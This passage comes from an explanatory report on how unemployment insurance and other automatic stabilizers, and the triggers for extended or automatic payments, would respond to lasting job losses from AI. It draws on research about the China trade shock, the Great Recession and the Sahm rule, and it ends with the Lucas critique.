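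The feedback seen in Italy should get weaker as labor's share of income falls. If wages are only 15 percent of costs, full indexation turns an initial price rise of 10 percent into less than 12 percent. But a different feedback could replace it. In Case 1, where a third of workers lose their jobs, keeping pensions in line with wages requires a payroll tax of 37.5 percent instead of 25 percent. If employers pay the tax and wages don't adjust, each worker costs 10 percent more, while the cost of a machine stays the same. Firms would then have a reason to automate more jobs, which would shrink the tax base again.

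An escape clause like the Dutch one could interrupt this cycle by holding benefits down. In Case 1, with 30 pensioners and 20 people out of work, the ratio of recipients to workers rises from 0.5 to 1.25, so the clause would apply. In Case 3 the ratio stays at 0.5 because nobody loses a job, so the normal link would remain and benefits would halve along with wages.

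## How well automatic stabilizers cover lasting job loss

Income taxes and unemployment benefits are automatic stabilizers. They respond to each household's own earnings within weeks, without needing a national index. A person who earns less owes less tax, and a person who loses a job can usually claim a benefit.

Suppose a worker earns 100, pays 30 in tax and keeps 70. The worker then loses the job and receives a benefit of 40. Earnings have fallen by 100 but take-home income by only 30, so the system has absorbed 70 percent of the loss, 30 through lower tax and 40 through the benefit. In general:

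share absorbed = (fall in taxes and contributions + rise in benefits) ÷ fall in income before tax

### How much of a shock the system absorbs

*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) estimated this share for the United States and 19 EU countries, using models that apply each country's tax and benefit rules to household survey data. The rules date from before 2008, so the results exclude government responses to the financial crisis.

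Dolls, Fuest and Peichl simulated two shocks. If every household's income falls by 5 percent, automatic stabilizers absorb 38 percent of the loss in the EU and 32 percent in the United States. If unemployment rises by 5 percentage points, they absorb 47 percent in the EU and 34 percent in the United States. The next table gives the breakdown from an earlier draft, *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2010), in which the EU figure for the unemployment shock was 48 percent.

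| Share of the loss absorbed by | EU, incomes fall 5% | US, incomes fall 5% | EU, unemployment rises | US, unemployment rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income taxes | 26% | 29% | 17% | 22% |
| Lower social contributions | 10% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Higher benefits | 2% | −1% | 19% | 7% |

Benefits respond to lost jobs but hardly at all to lower pay. They would therefore help in Case 1, where a third of workers lose their jobs, but do very little in Case 3, where everyone keeps a job at half the pay.

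The results also vary a lot within Europe. Denmark's system absorbs 71 percent of the unemployment shock and Estonia's only 17 percent, partly because many Estonian benefits at the time required a job.

Most of the cushioning in the United States comes from people owing less tax when their income falls. By this measure, the system would still absorb about 27 percent of the unemployment shock if benefits didn't rise, but a lower tax bill doesn't give people without income money to live on.

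### Which parts steady the economy

Cushioning household incomes doesn't necessarily prevent the economy from shrinking. McKay and Reis (2015) studied this in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, using a model of the American economy. In the model, a fifth of households are patient and own the firms, while the rest have few savings or none. People who lose their jobs first receive unemployment benefits and, if they don't find work, eventually move to safety-net payments such as food stamps.

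McKay and Reis weakened one stabilizer at a time and calculated the resulting change in the variance of output, a measure of how much output fluctuates.

| Change to the system | Variance of output | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut sales, property and corporate tax rates by a tenth | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| Cut unemployment and safety-net payments by 80% | +6.0% | 0.0% |
| Replace the progressive income tax with a flat tax | +0.2% | +4.5% |
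| All of these, with smaller swings in the deficit | −2.3% | +5.7% |

Only the payments to people without jobs do much to steady output. In the model, they do so more through redistribution than by keeping people spending. Better-off households pay for the transfers and work more to make up for the tax, while the recipients have no working hours to cut. The effect on spending, which is the usual explanation, is weak in the model.

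The stabilizers add little stability because the central bank already steadies the economy by changing interest rates. They help more when rates are near zero and the central bank can't cut them further. In a simulated recession of this kind, the poorer group's consumption falls by about 10 percent with the stabilizers and 15 percent without them.

In the model, the strongest case for these programs is the insurance and redistribution they provide, which people need even outside recessions and would still need if a shock never ended. For the poorer households, weakening all the stabilizers is about as bad as losing 15 percent of their consumption, and for some of those without jobs it is as bad as losing 37 percent. Nearly all of this harm comes from losing insurance and redistribution. But the safety-net payment in the model continues for as long as a person is out of work, and real programs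 are often less reliable.

### What the estimates assume

Both studies describe temporary downturns. In McKay and Reis's model, a productivity shock shrinks by about a quarter every three months, so only a tenth remains after two years. Dolls and colleagues calculate the immediate effect of a shock and don't follow households over time.

Dolls and colleagues also estimate how much the stabilizers support spending, assuming that households with enough savings keep spending as before. That is reasonable if people expect their income to recover, but people who expected a permanent loss would probably cut back even if they had savings.

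How long job loss lasts also matters for the government's budget. Lower tax revenue and higher benefits add to government debt, which is easier to repay once the economy recovers. In McKay and Reis's model, if the government has to raise tax rates on work, spending and investment to repay it, the stabilizers do harm, and weakening them would reduce the variance of output by 12 percent.

Europe's debt crisis gives some idea of what happens when a slump outlasts a government's ability to borrow. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues measured the combined effect of automatic stabilizers and new government decisions in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*. Together they absorbed 48 percent of income shocks in the euro zone in 2008 but 24 percent in 2011, as fiscal policy became much more restrictive. In some of the worst-hit countries, taxes and benefits increased income losses in some years.

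### What happened after Chinese competition

The best evidence on a lasting shock comes from American factory towns. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the pressure this put on industries such as textiles and furniture.

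*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson) studied 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, comparing areas whose industries faced more Chinese competition with areas that faced less. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. Only about a quarter of this decline came from people becoming unemployed. The rest came from people leaving the labor force, whom a trigger based on unemployment would have missed.

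The same increase in imports raised yearly government transfers by about $58 per resident.

| Program | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
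| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All transfers, including others | $57.73 |

The estimates for medical benefits, unemployment benefits and Trade Adjustment Assistance are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. But unemployment insurance, the main program for people who lose their jobs, clearly contributed little. Disability benefits contributed more than twice as much, and about one in ten people who lost employment ended up receiving them.

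Yearly wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while transfers rose by $58 per resident. These figures aren't directly comparable, because residents include children and retired people. Divided among workers only, the increase in transfers was $113. There are more working-age adults than workers, so transfers made up for less than about a fifth of the lost wages. Much of the increase came as medical care, which households can't spend on rent.

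Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, was the one program designed for this problem. It grew by a larger percentage than any other program, but from a tiny base. In 2007 it paid about $2 per resident, compared with about $300 for Social Security disability benefits. A similar program for jobs lost to AI could also stay small, especially if workers had to prove that AI was the cause.

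*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed these areas until 2019. Competition from China had stopped intensifying around 2010, but employment and income in the exposed areas were still lower nine years later. Transfers also remained higher, mostly through Social Security and Medicare. To get these benefits, people generally had to retire or show that they were medically unable to work. Income assistance for poor households hardly responded over this longer period.

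Local economies recovered better from the Great Recession than from the China shock. In the hardest-hit areas, the effect on employment in 2016 was less than a third of its 2009 peak, though the recovery then stalled. The decline of coal after 1980 was more like the China shock, and employment in mining areas was still depressed 26 years after the decline began. In both coal towns and factory towns, job losses therefore lasted much longer than the recessions that stabilizers were designed for.

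National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the "China Shock"* (2024) compares the 2013 study's implied loss of about 90,000 manufacturing jobs a year with the roughly five million American workers who leave their employers in a typical month. This is a fair objection to treating the China shock as a national catastrophe, but most people who leave a job soon find another, and many in these towns didn't. The 2013 study also can't establish how many jobs the whole country lost, because it compares areas with one another.

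### Benefits that run out or never start

Unemployment insurance has a time limit because it is meant to support people until they find their next job. In the United States the limit is about half a year, according to a reader's comment on The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. The Extended Benefits program can lengthen it.

If a benefit replaces half of a worker's old pay for six months, the share of lost pay it covers depends on how long the worker is jobless:

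| Time without a job | Share of lost pay replaced |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 5% |

The time limit matters even more when automation is gradual. Suppose the 20 job losses in Case 1 happen over ten years, two a year, and nobody who loses a job finds another. Each person collects for six months, so on average one person is receiving a benefit at any time, and spending stays low and stable. After ten years, 20 people are out of work, but still only one is receiving a benefit.

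Similarly, even in ordinary times, about 2 percent of the population in McKay and Reis's model receives unemployment benefits, while almost 9 percent has moved on to the safety net.

Unemployment benefits also depend on past earnings, so someone who has never had a job, such as a graduate looking for a first one, gets nothing. Freelancers often don't qualify either. The decline in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them. If employers automated the 20 jobs in Case 1 as older workers retired, without laying anyone off, unemployment insurance might pay nothing.

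The system works better for people who qualify. East and Simon (2024), in *The safety net and job loss*, used surveys from 1996 to 2013 to follow Americans who lost their jobs. Cash programs and close substitutes, such as food stamps, replaced 32 percent of their lost income over about two years, much more than the 7 percent that benefits absorb in Dolls and colleagues' simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation's newly unemployed people resemble those already out of work, many of whom may not have been receiving benefits.

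An earlier version of East and Simon's study, *How Well Insured are Job Losers?*, found that unemployment insurance was the largest source of support, but that the neediest workers had less protection than middle and higher earners. In *High-income earners have sturdier safety net after job loss* (2021), East suggests that work-history requirements may explain part of this gap.

### Should governments expand unemployment insurance?

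The Argument favors strengthening unemployment insurance over creating new programs for AI. Nobody knows which workers AI will affect, and a program for one group could easily cover the wrong one. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said nobody should train as a radiologist, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and pays people regardless of why their jobs disappeared.

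The article supports this with a study of telephone operators. When machines took over their work, the operators suffered, but the next generation found other jobs. If AI has the same effect, unemployment insurance would reach the people harmed, but it would miss many of them if firms mainly stop hiring beginners. According to the article, AI probably did not cause the recent decline in young people's employment, and young workers will probably adapt more easily than older ones.

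The National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, wants Congress to repair unemployment insurance before it is needed. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* points out that since the Great Recession, many states have cut benefits, tightened eligibility and shortened the time people can collect. When the pandemic came, Congress had to create three new programs, which state agencies had to run with outdated computers and too few staff.

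NELP says that each dollar of benefits generates almost two dollars of local economic activity, which seems optimistic as a general rule. In McKay and Reis's model, moving a dollar to the neediest households raises output by only 23 cents in the first year, though the effect could be larger when interest rates are near zero. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, later work by McKay and Reis still found that the need to steady the economy justifies benefits that replace 13 percentage points more of past wages.

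Opponents argue that the safety net is already large. The New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), republished by the American Enterprise Institute, notes that the federal government spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programs for people with low incomes. It criticizes Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to revive Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered people whom regular unemployment insurance excludes and had an improper-payment rate of 36 percent.

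Income assistance for poor households barely responded to the China shock, so the total is less reassuring than it sounds. The fraud is a more serious objection. NELP blames it partly on the rush to build new programs with old technology, which is a reason to prepare early. But some of the fraud may be harder to avoid, because an agency can check a laid-off employee's claim against wage records but has much less evidence when the applicant never had a job.

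The op-ed proposes merging 70 smaller programs, worth over $115 billion a year, into a grant that states could spend on retraining, relocation or other needs. States could then respond to local conditions, but the grant would have a fixed limit, so spending would no longer grow automatically when more people lost their jobs, as it does with an automatic stabilizer.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that earlier aid did little for displaced workers and that more aid could leave millions idle. Economists take the concern about idleness seriously. In a version of McKay and Reis's model where finding a job takes effort, higher benefits in a recession lead people to search less, which prolongs the recession.

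Discouraging people from looking for work harms the economy when employers need workers, but much less when machines can do the same work cheaply. The present system also discourages work. In the towns exposed to Chinese competition, much of the additional help went to people who had retired or qualified as disabled, and disability benefits in particular are hard to combine with a return to work.

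The reader who commented on The Argument's article argues that if AI eliminated nearly all jobs, unemployment insurance's six-month limit and its requirement to keep applying for work would make no sense. Without them, people laid off from a good job would receive an income indefinitely, while students who graduated a year too late would get nothing. Removing the work-history requirement as well would fix that, but it would turn unemployment insurance into a basic income.

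## Payments switched on by a threshold

A less drastic reform keeps the time limit on unemployment insurance but uses a trigger to lengthen it automatically when jobs are scarce.

A trigger can miss a real need or fire when there is none. A lower threshold causes fewer misses but more false alarms. Averaging the index over several months prevents some false alarms but delays the payment. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4 to 10 percent in one month and stays there. The three-month average is 6 percent in the first month, 8 in the second and 10 in the third, so a payment that starts at 8.5 percent begins two months late.

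The cost of a false alarm depends on who gets the money. Longer unemployment insurance goes only to people who are out of work, so an unnecessary extension wastes relatively little. A payment to every household costs the full amount whether or not anyone needs it.

### How the American extension works

American unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970, adds 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. The federal government and the state normally each pay half the cost of the extra weeks.

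The program uses two indexes. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number in jobs that the insurance covers. The total unemployment rate comes from the household survey and includes unemployed people who don't claim benefits. The table shows the rules as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

| Index | Which states use it | Threshold | Look-back test | Extra weeks |
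|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average | All | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate, 13-week average | Those that choose to | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate, 3-month average | Those that choose to | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total rate, 3-month average | The same states | 8% | The same | 20 |

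The look-back test requires unemployment to be higher than it recently was, as well as high. Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, cite research suggesting that Congress used the test mainly because seasonally adjusting weekly claims was difficult and expensive. Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids the need for that adjustment. The test also keeps a state with permanently high unemployment from drawing an emergency benefit every year.

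When a state stops meeting the conditions, extended benefits end for everyone, including people who have used only a few of their extra weeks.

### When the triggers failed

In the Great Recession, the triggers fired late. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national unemployment rate didn't reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months after the recession began. Many states had also never adopted the total unemployment rate as an index, although the Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) had found that using it would cover substantially more of the people who run out of regular benefits.

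Congress filled the gap with a temporary emergency program. According to the Congressional Research Service, this program paid about $231 billion between 2008 and 2014, while Extended Benefits, the automatic program designed for this kind of recession, paid about $29 billion.

The look-back test then turned benefits off too early. California's extension began in March 2009, when its unemployment rate was 9.7 percent, and ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9 percent. To pass the test at 10.9 percent, the state needed a rate of 9.9 percent or less in one of the earlier years, but its rate had been above 10 percent for more than three years. Nearly 100,000 Californians lost their benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *230,000 Long-Term Unemployed Lost Jobless Benefits This Week* counted 25 high-unemployment states where the extension had ended since the start of 2012, affecting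 more than 400,000 people.

Congress anticipated this problem and in December 2010 temporarily let states compare their unemployment rate with the rate in any of the previous three years instead of two. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) lists Alabama's rate as 9.9 percent, which was 108 percent of the rate a year earlier and 98 percent of the rate two years earlier, so the state would have failed the normal test. But it was 202 percent of the rate three years earlier, so Alabama's benefits continued. Arizona, at 9.3 percent, still used the two-year test and had lost its extension in June.

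The extra year only postponed the problem. Alabama and five other states failed even the three-year test in spring 2012, according to a notice from the Employment and Training Administration (2012). Congress could have changed the test again when it renewed emergency benefits that year, but it didn't.

The pandemic exposed a different flaw. Since 1980, the insured unemployment rate has left out people who receive extended benefits. When many people use up their regular benefits and move to extended ones, the rate falls as if they had found jobs. In Minnesota it fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020, below the 5 percent threshold, and extended benefits ended. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41 percent if it had included people receiving extended benefits. They found the same problem in more than 30 states and territories, where over 300,000 people had been receiving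 them. Some of these people could move to an emergency program that Congress had just renewed, so not all of them lost their income.

### Did Congress do better than a formula?

Given this record, economists have long recommended better triggers. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested some by simulating American unemployment from 2001 to 2015 under 18 rules. They unexpectedly found that, at the same cost, the extensions Congress actually passed went, on average, to people in weaker labor markets than extensions under any of the automatic rules would have.

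But Congress was unreliable in other ways. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. Even a short lapse can leave people without benefits for months. When Congress let the pandemic programs expire in December 2020, about 185,000 Californians ran out of benefits early, and they couldn't claim again until March even though Congress renewed the programs within days. The maximum extension also fell from 67 weeks to zero in January 2014.

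The cost is also disputed. The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank, concluded that one proposal for automatic benefits would have greatly increased spending in the past two recessions. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that designs with three or four levels of extension would have cost about as much as Congress spent anyway. Both findings can be true because the cost depends mostly on how generous the levels are.

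During the pandemic, Senator Michael Bennet proposed a more generous version in *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Automatically Respond to Deteriorating Economic Conditions*. It would have added 13 weeks of benefits at the start of a downturn and 13 more each time unemployment passed 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 percent. The plan had no look-back test, so the extra weeks would have stayed available for as long as unemployment stayed high. But in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, each person could have collected for at most 91 weeks, and anyone still out of work after that would have received no more benefits.

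### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Employment Insurance program adjusts in more and smaller steps than the American program. It divides the country into regions and normally makes it easier to qualify where unemployment is higher. A worker needs 700 hours of insured work in the past year if the regional unemployment rate is 6 percent or less. The requirement falls by 35 hours for each additional percentage point, down to 420 hours where the rate is above 13 percent. Benefits also last longer in regions with high unemployment.

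Because the Canadian scale moves in small steps, a slight error in the unemployment rate affects only people within 35 hours of qualifying, while under the American design it can cut off a whole state. But the Canadian scale shares the American design's weakness when people stop looking for work. Suppose a region has 1,000 people in its labor force, 135 of them unemployed, for a rate of 13.5 percent. If 50 of the unemployed stop looking, the rate falls to 8.9 percent (85 ÷ 950), and the next person to lose a job needs 595 hours of work to qualify instead of 420.

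The government suspended the regional scale during the pandemic. In August 2020 it began to treat every region as if unemployment were at least 13.1 percent, which lowered the requirement to 420 hours everywhere. It later gave claimants extra credit toward those hours. From September 2021 it required 420 hours in every region for a year. People whose workplaces had closed couldn't build up hours no matter where they lived, so regional unemployment rates were a poor guide to who needed help.

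### The Sahm rule

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments triggered by a rise in unemployment, not its level. The trigger, now best known as a recession indicator called the Sahm rule, is met when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the previous 12 months. The government would pay everyone the same amount, at a total cost of 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year. Payments would continue in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points in total.

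Sahm used the change in unemployment because its normal level varies over time, so a fixed threshold of 6 percent might be too low in one decade and too high in another. The rule would have identified every recession in the previous 50 years without a false alarm.

In July 2024 the Sahm rule gave a false alarm, at least as a recession signal. It was triggered when unemployment reached 4.3 percent, up from 3.4 percent in April 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* reports that, as of April 2026, the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025.

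A few days before the signal, Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's view that the rule was probably exaggerating the weakness of the job market because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of labor. On the day of the signal, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm was not concerned that the country was already in a recession.

The table shows how labor supply affects the unemployment rate, using a labor force of 100 people.

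| | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 4 | 4.0% |
| One person loses a job and keeps looking | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |
| One newcomer starts looking for a job | 96 | 5 | 5.0% |
| One person loses a job and stops looking | 95 | 4 | 4.0% |

The Sahm rule would trigger in the second and third rows if the unemployment rate stayed at those levels for three months, even though nobody lost a job in the third row. It wouldn't trigger in the fourth row, despite the job loss there. In 2001 and 2008, it triggered mainly because more people were unemployed, and labor force growth contributed little, according to Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024).

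If Sahm's payments had been law in 2024, the signal would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments, based on a GDP of about $29 trillion. The money wasn't needed as recession relief, but some people did need help. In January 2026 Sahm told Fortune (2026) that companies were laying off few people but also hiring very few, and worried that policymakers who watch only for the usual signs of a recession would ignore people who can't find a job. So far, AI's effect on young workers fits this pattern better than it fits a recession.

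Applying the rule to individual states would cause more false alarms, because state unemployment rates are harder to estimate. In Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' data, state unemployment often stayed the same or fell after a state version of the rule was triggered. After the national rule was triggered, unemployment never fell within six months.

### Triggers proposed for AI

Several 2026 proposals would use triggers to respond to job losses from AI. Anthropic describes three tiers of disruption, based mainly on the unemployment rate.

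| Unemployment | Main policies |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for every American, temporary pay supplements for people who move to lower-paid jobs, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with a uniform automatic trigger, and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
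| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves toward the same amount for everyone, with new taxes to fund it |

The second tier would fill some gaps in today's system by letting new graduates receive money after a documented job search. For the third tier, Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to their old wages becomes hard to justify once they have been out of work for years. It names a universal basic income and higher taxes on capital gains as candidates but doesn't yet recommend either.

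The framework is incomplete as a trigger. It doesn't specify whether 10 percent is a national or a state rate, how long unemployment has to stay there, or when the support would end. The other statistics Anthropic wants governments to watch have no thresholds, so they can't trigger payments automatically. "Historical peaks" is also ambiguous, because the highest monthly rate in the modern survey is just under 15 percent, in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent.

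A threshold of 10 percent is also high. American unemployment has reached it only three times since 1948, in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020. Extended Benefits already provides its maximum at 8 percent. Anthropic describes the framework as initial, so these details could change.

OpenAI's proposal is much less specific. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes first making existing programs work properly, then expanding cash, training and wage insurance automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds." This summary gives no index, threshold or payment amount. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory.

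Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. It would pay Americans directly and also fund job training and oversight of AI. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers:

- a sustained fall in labor force participation
- "wage compression" in affected sectors
- rapid growth in productivity from AI without matching job growth

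Bores wants real-world conditions, not politicians' discretion, to trigger the program. That would require numerical thresholds, and the article gives none. "Wage compression" could mean falling pay or a narrowing gap between high and low earners. A memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* says payments would start when AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, which is no more precise.

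### The three test cases

The next table applies these triggers to the three test cases. Case 1, in which 20 of 60 workers lose their jobs, appears twice because the result depends on whether those 20 keep looking for work. In the table, wage compression means falling average pay, and the change is assumed to be sudden.

| | Case 1: all 20 keep looking | Case 1: all 20 stop looking | Case 2: same jobs and pay | Case 3: same jobs, half the pay |
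|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended Benefits (total rate) | On, for about two years | Off | Off | Off |
| Sahm's payments | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Anthropic's 10% tier | Reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Bores: falling participation | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Bores: falling wages | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Bores: productivity without job growth | On | On | On | On |

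In Case 1, unemployment reaches the 10 percent threshold for Anthropic's second tier only if at least five of the 20 keep searching. With five, the rate is 11 percent (5 ÷ 45), and with four it is 9 percent. In the areas that faced Chinese competition, about a quarter of the fall in employment showed up as unemployment. A quarter of the 20 is five people, so at that proportion unemployment would barely pass the threshold even though a third of all jobs had been lost. The third tier requires seven people to keep searching if "historical peaks" means the 2020 figure, and 14 if it means the 1933 estimate.

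Tracking wages as well, as Anthropic suggests, would reveal the pay cut in Case 3, but a government would still have to decide how to respond.

Bores's productivity trigger fires in all three cases, because output per worker at least doubles and no new jobs appear. Whether it should fire in Case 2 is debatable. Nobody is worse off in that case, but workers get none of the gain, and Bores intends the dividend to share that gain as well as to insure against job loss. A trigger that fired regardless of what caused the productivity growth would also fire in ordinary times, such as after the 2001 recession, when American productivity grew quickly while employment kept falling until 2003. Bores's trigger avoids this only if someone can show that the productivity growth came from AI.

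### When a lasting loss starts to look normal

A look-back test can turn benefits off when the job market has stopped getting worse, even if it hasn't recovered. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4 to 10 percent and stays there. Extended Benefits turns on and passes the look-back test for about two years, because the earlier rate was much lower. After that, the earlier rate is also 10 percent, so the program turns off. People who lost their jobs at the start would have used up their benefits long before then, since 26 weeks of regular benefits plus 20 weeks of extended benefits is less than a year. The cutoff would affect people who lost their jobs in the second or third year, when finding work was just as hard.

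A slow loss can escape these triggers more completely. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and rises steadily by 0.4 points a year:

- The Sahm rule never fires, because the rate is never more than 0.4 points above its lowest point in the previous 12 months.
- Extended Benefits turns on after about six years, at 6.5 percent. It turns off after 12 years, when the rate passes 8.8 percent, because 8.8 is exactly 110 percent of the 8.0 percent of two years earlier.
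- Anthropic's second tier begins after 15 years, at 10 percent.

Extended Benefits would therefore end while unemployment was at its highest level so far and still rising.

One solution is to start and stop payments under different conditions. *Automatic Stabilizers* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) models a payment that starts when unemployment rises by half a percentage point over three months and stops only when it falls below 5 percent. After a sudden and lasting job loss, this payment would continue indefinitely. But it would never start in the slow case, where unemployment rises by only 0.1 points every three months. Bennet's fixed thresholds would work in both cases, as long as people kept looking for work.

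An emergency program with no look-back test can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Payroll taxes on employers fund unemployment insurance, so it would also need another source of money if payrolls didn't recover. A government might reasonably want to review the program after a few years, but it could do so without cutting everyone off first.

### Can a rule establish that AI was the cause?

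OpenAI and Bores both want payments to respond specifically to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) goes further and proposes a separate insurance program for workers displaced by AI. It covers benefits and funding in some detail but not how to establish that AI caused a particular job loss.

Some existing programs depend on the cause of job loss. Disaster Unemployment Assistance covers people who lose their jobs as a direct result of a major disaster. That rule is workable because the government declares the disaster, which has a date and a place. Trade Adjustment Assistance requires a link to foreign competition, which is harder to show, and the program paid very little in the towns that needed it.

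Proving that AI caused a job loss would usually be harder still. The cause is fairly clear if a company replaces its call center with software. But a company that doesn't use AI could lose customers to a rival that does, and then lay off its staff. A firm could also use AI to avoid replacing workers who retire. Nobody loses a job in that case, and the person who would have been hired has no way to prove it. The payroll data suggest that this last case has been the most common of the three so far.

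Estimates for the whole economy avoid the need for individual proof, but they depend on researchers' choices. For example, adjusting for education cuts Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimated employment gap from about 18 points to 9. If the law started payments at a gap of 10 points, that choice would determine whether anyone got paid. Anthropic recommends that AI companies and employers report how they use AI and how it affects their workforce. Such reports would help, although heavy use of AI in an occupation doesn't show whether it is replacing people or making them more productive.

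The best argument for identifying the cause of job losses is that those caused by AI may last longer. AI Frontiers argues that workers whose industry AI makes obsolete can't wait for it to recover and may need to train for a new field. A program limited to these workers could afford to be more generous.

The cause of a layoff is a poor guide to how long someone will be out of work. Suppose two bookkeepers lose their jobs in the same month, one because of AI and the other because the employer went bankrupt. If AI has reduced the demand for bookkeepers, both will have trouble finding another job, and it would be hard to justify giving only one of them extra support. A rule could instead base extra support on how long people have been out of work, or on how much hiring there is in their occupation. Both are easier to measure than the cause of a layoff and reflect what people need.

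Governments can still make AI companies pay without proving who lost a job to AI. Bores would tax commercial AI use by the token, the small unit of text that AI models process, and give the government the right to buy shares in leading AI companies at a set price. AI Frontiers suggests higher contributions from companies that use more AI. Revenue would grow with AI use, while payments could go to anyone who lost work for any reason. But the tax would apply equally to AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, so it could also discourage the uses that raise wages.

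## Why rules calibrated on past data fail when the economy changes

Designers of transfers choose numbers that would have worked in the past. Sahm's threshold, a rise in unemployment of half a percentage point, fits 50 years of American recessions. Designers also set the size of benefits using past data on how much income people lose and how they respond to support. These numbers are useful only while unemployment rises in recessions, and people lose income and respond to support, much as they did before.

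### Lucas's argument

The classic warning about this comes from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper from 1976. At the time, governments used statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. Economists estimated a model from past data, then changed the tax rate or interest rate in it and kept everything else the same. Lucas argued that this couldn't work, for three reasons that build on each other:

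1. The equations in such a model describe people's decisions, such as how much households spend or how much firms invest.
2. People look ahead when they make these decisions, so their choices depend on the taxes, prices and incomes they expect.
3. A new policy changes what they can expect.

A new policy therefore changes the equations that economists are using to predict its effects. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

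One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and then firms expect them to end.

Suppose a new machine costs 100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, the interest rate is 14 percent, and the credit pays 10 percent of the price. Using a machine for a year costs the purchase price plus interest, minus what the machine is worth afterwards. Without a credit, that is 114 − 85 = 29. With a permanent credit, a firm pays 90, but the used machine is worth 10 percent less because its buyers could get the credit on a new one. The cost is 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit is about to end, the used machine will be worth the full 85, so the cost is 102.6 − 85 = 17.6.

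Firms that expect a credit soon also have a reason to wait, which raises the cost of buying now. The table applies Lucas's formula to three sets of expectations.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit will be permanent once it starts | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| The credit lasts a year and returns after about five years | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
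| The credit is available every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

The same 10 percent credit has about 4.5 times the effect on costs in the second row as in the first, and almost seven times in the third. Lucas expected the true ratios to be somewhat smaller, because firms can't adjust their investment immediately. Still, an estimate from one row would be badly wrong for another.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that a model can predict what would happen under a different policy. Lucas noted that forecasters kept correcting their models for recent errors and gave little weight to old data. These practices work well for predicting the next few quarters.

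### Two reasons a rule can go out of date

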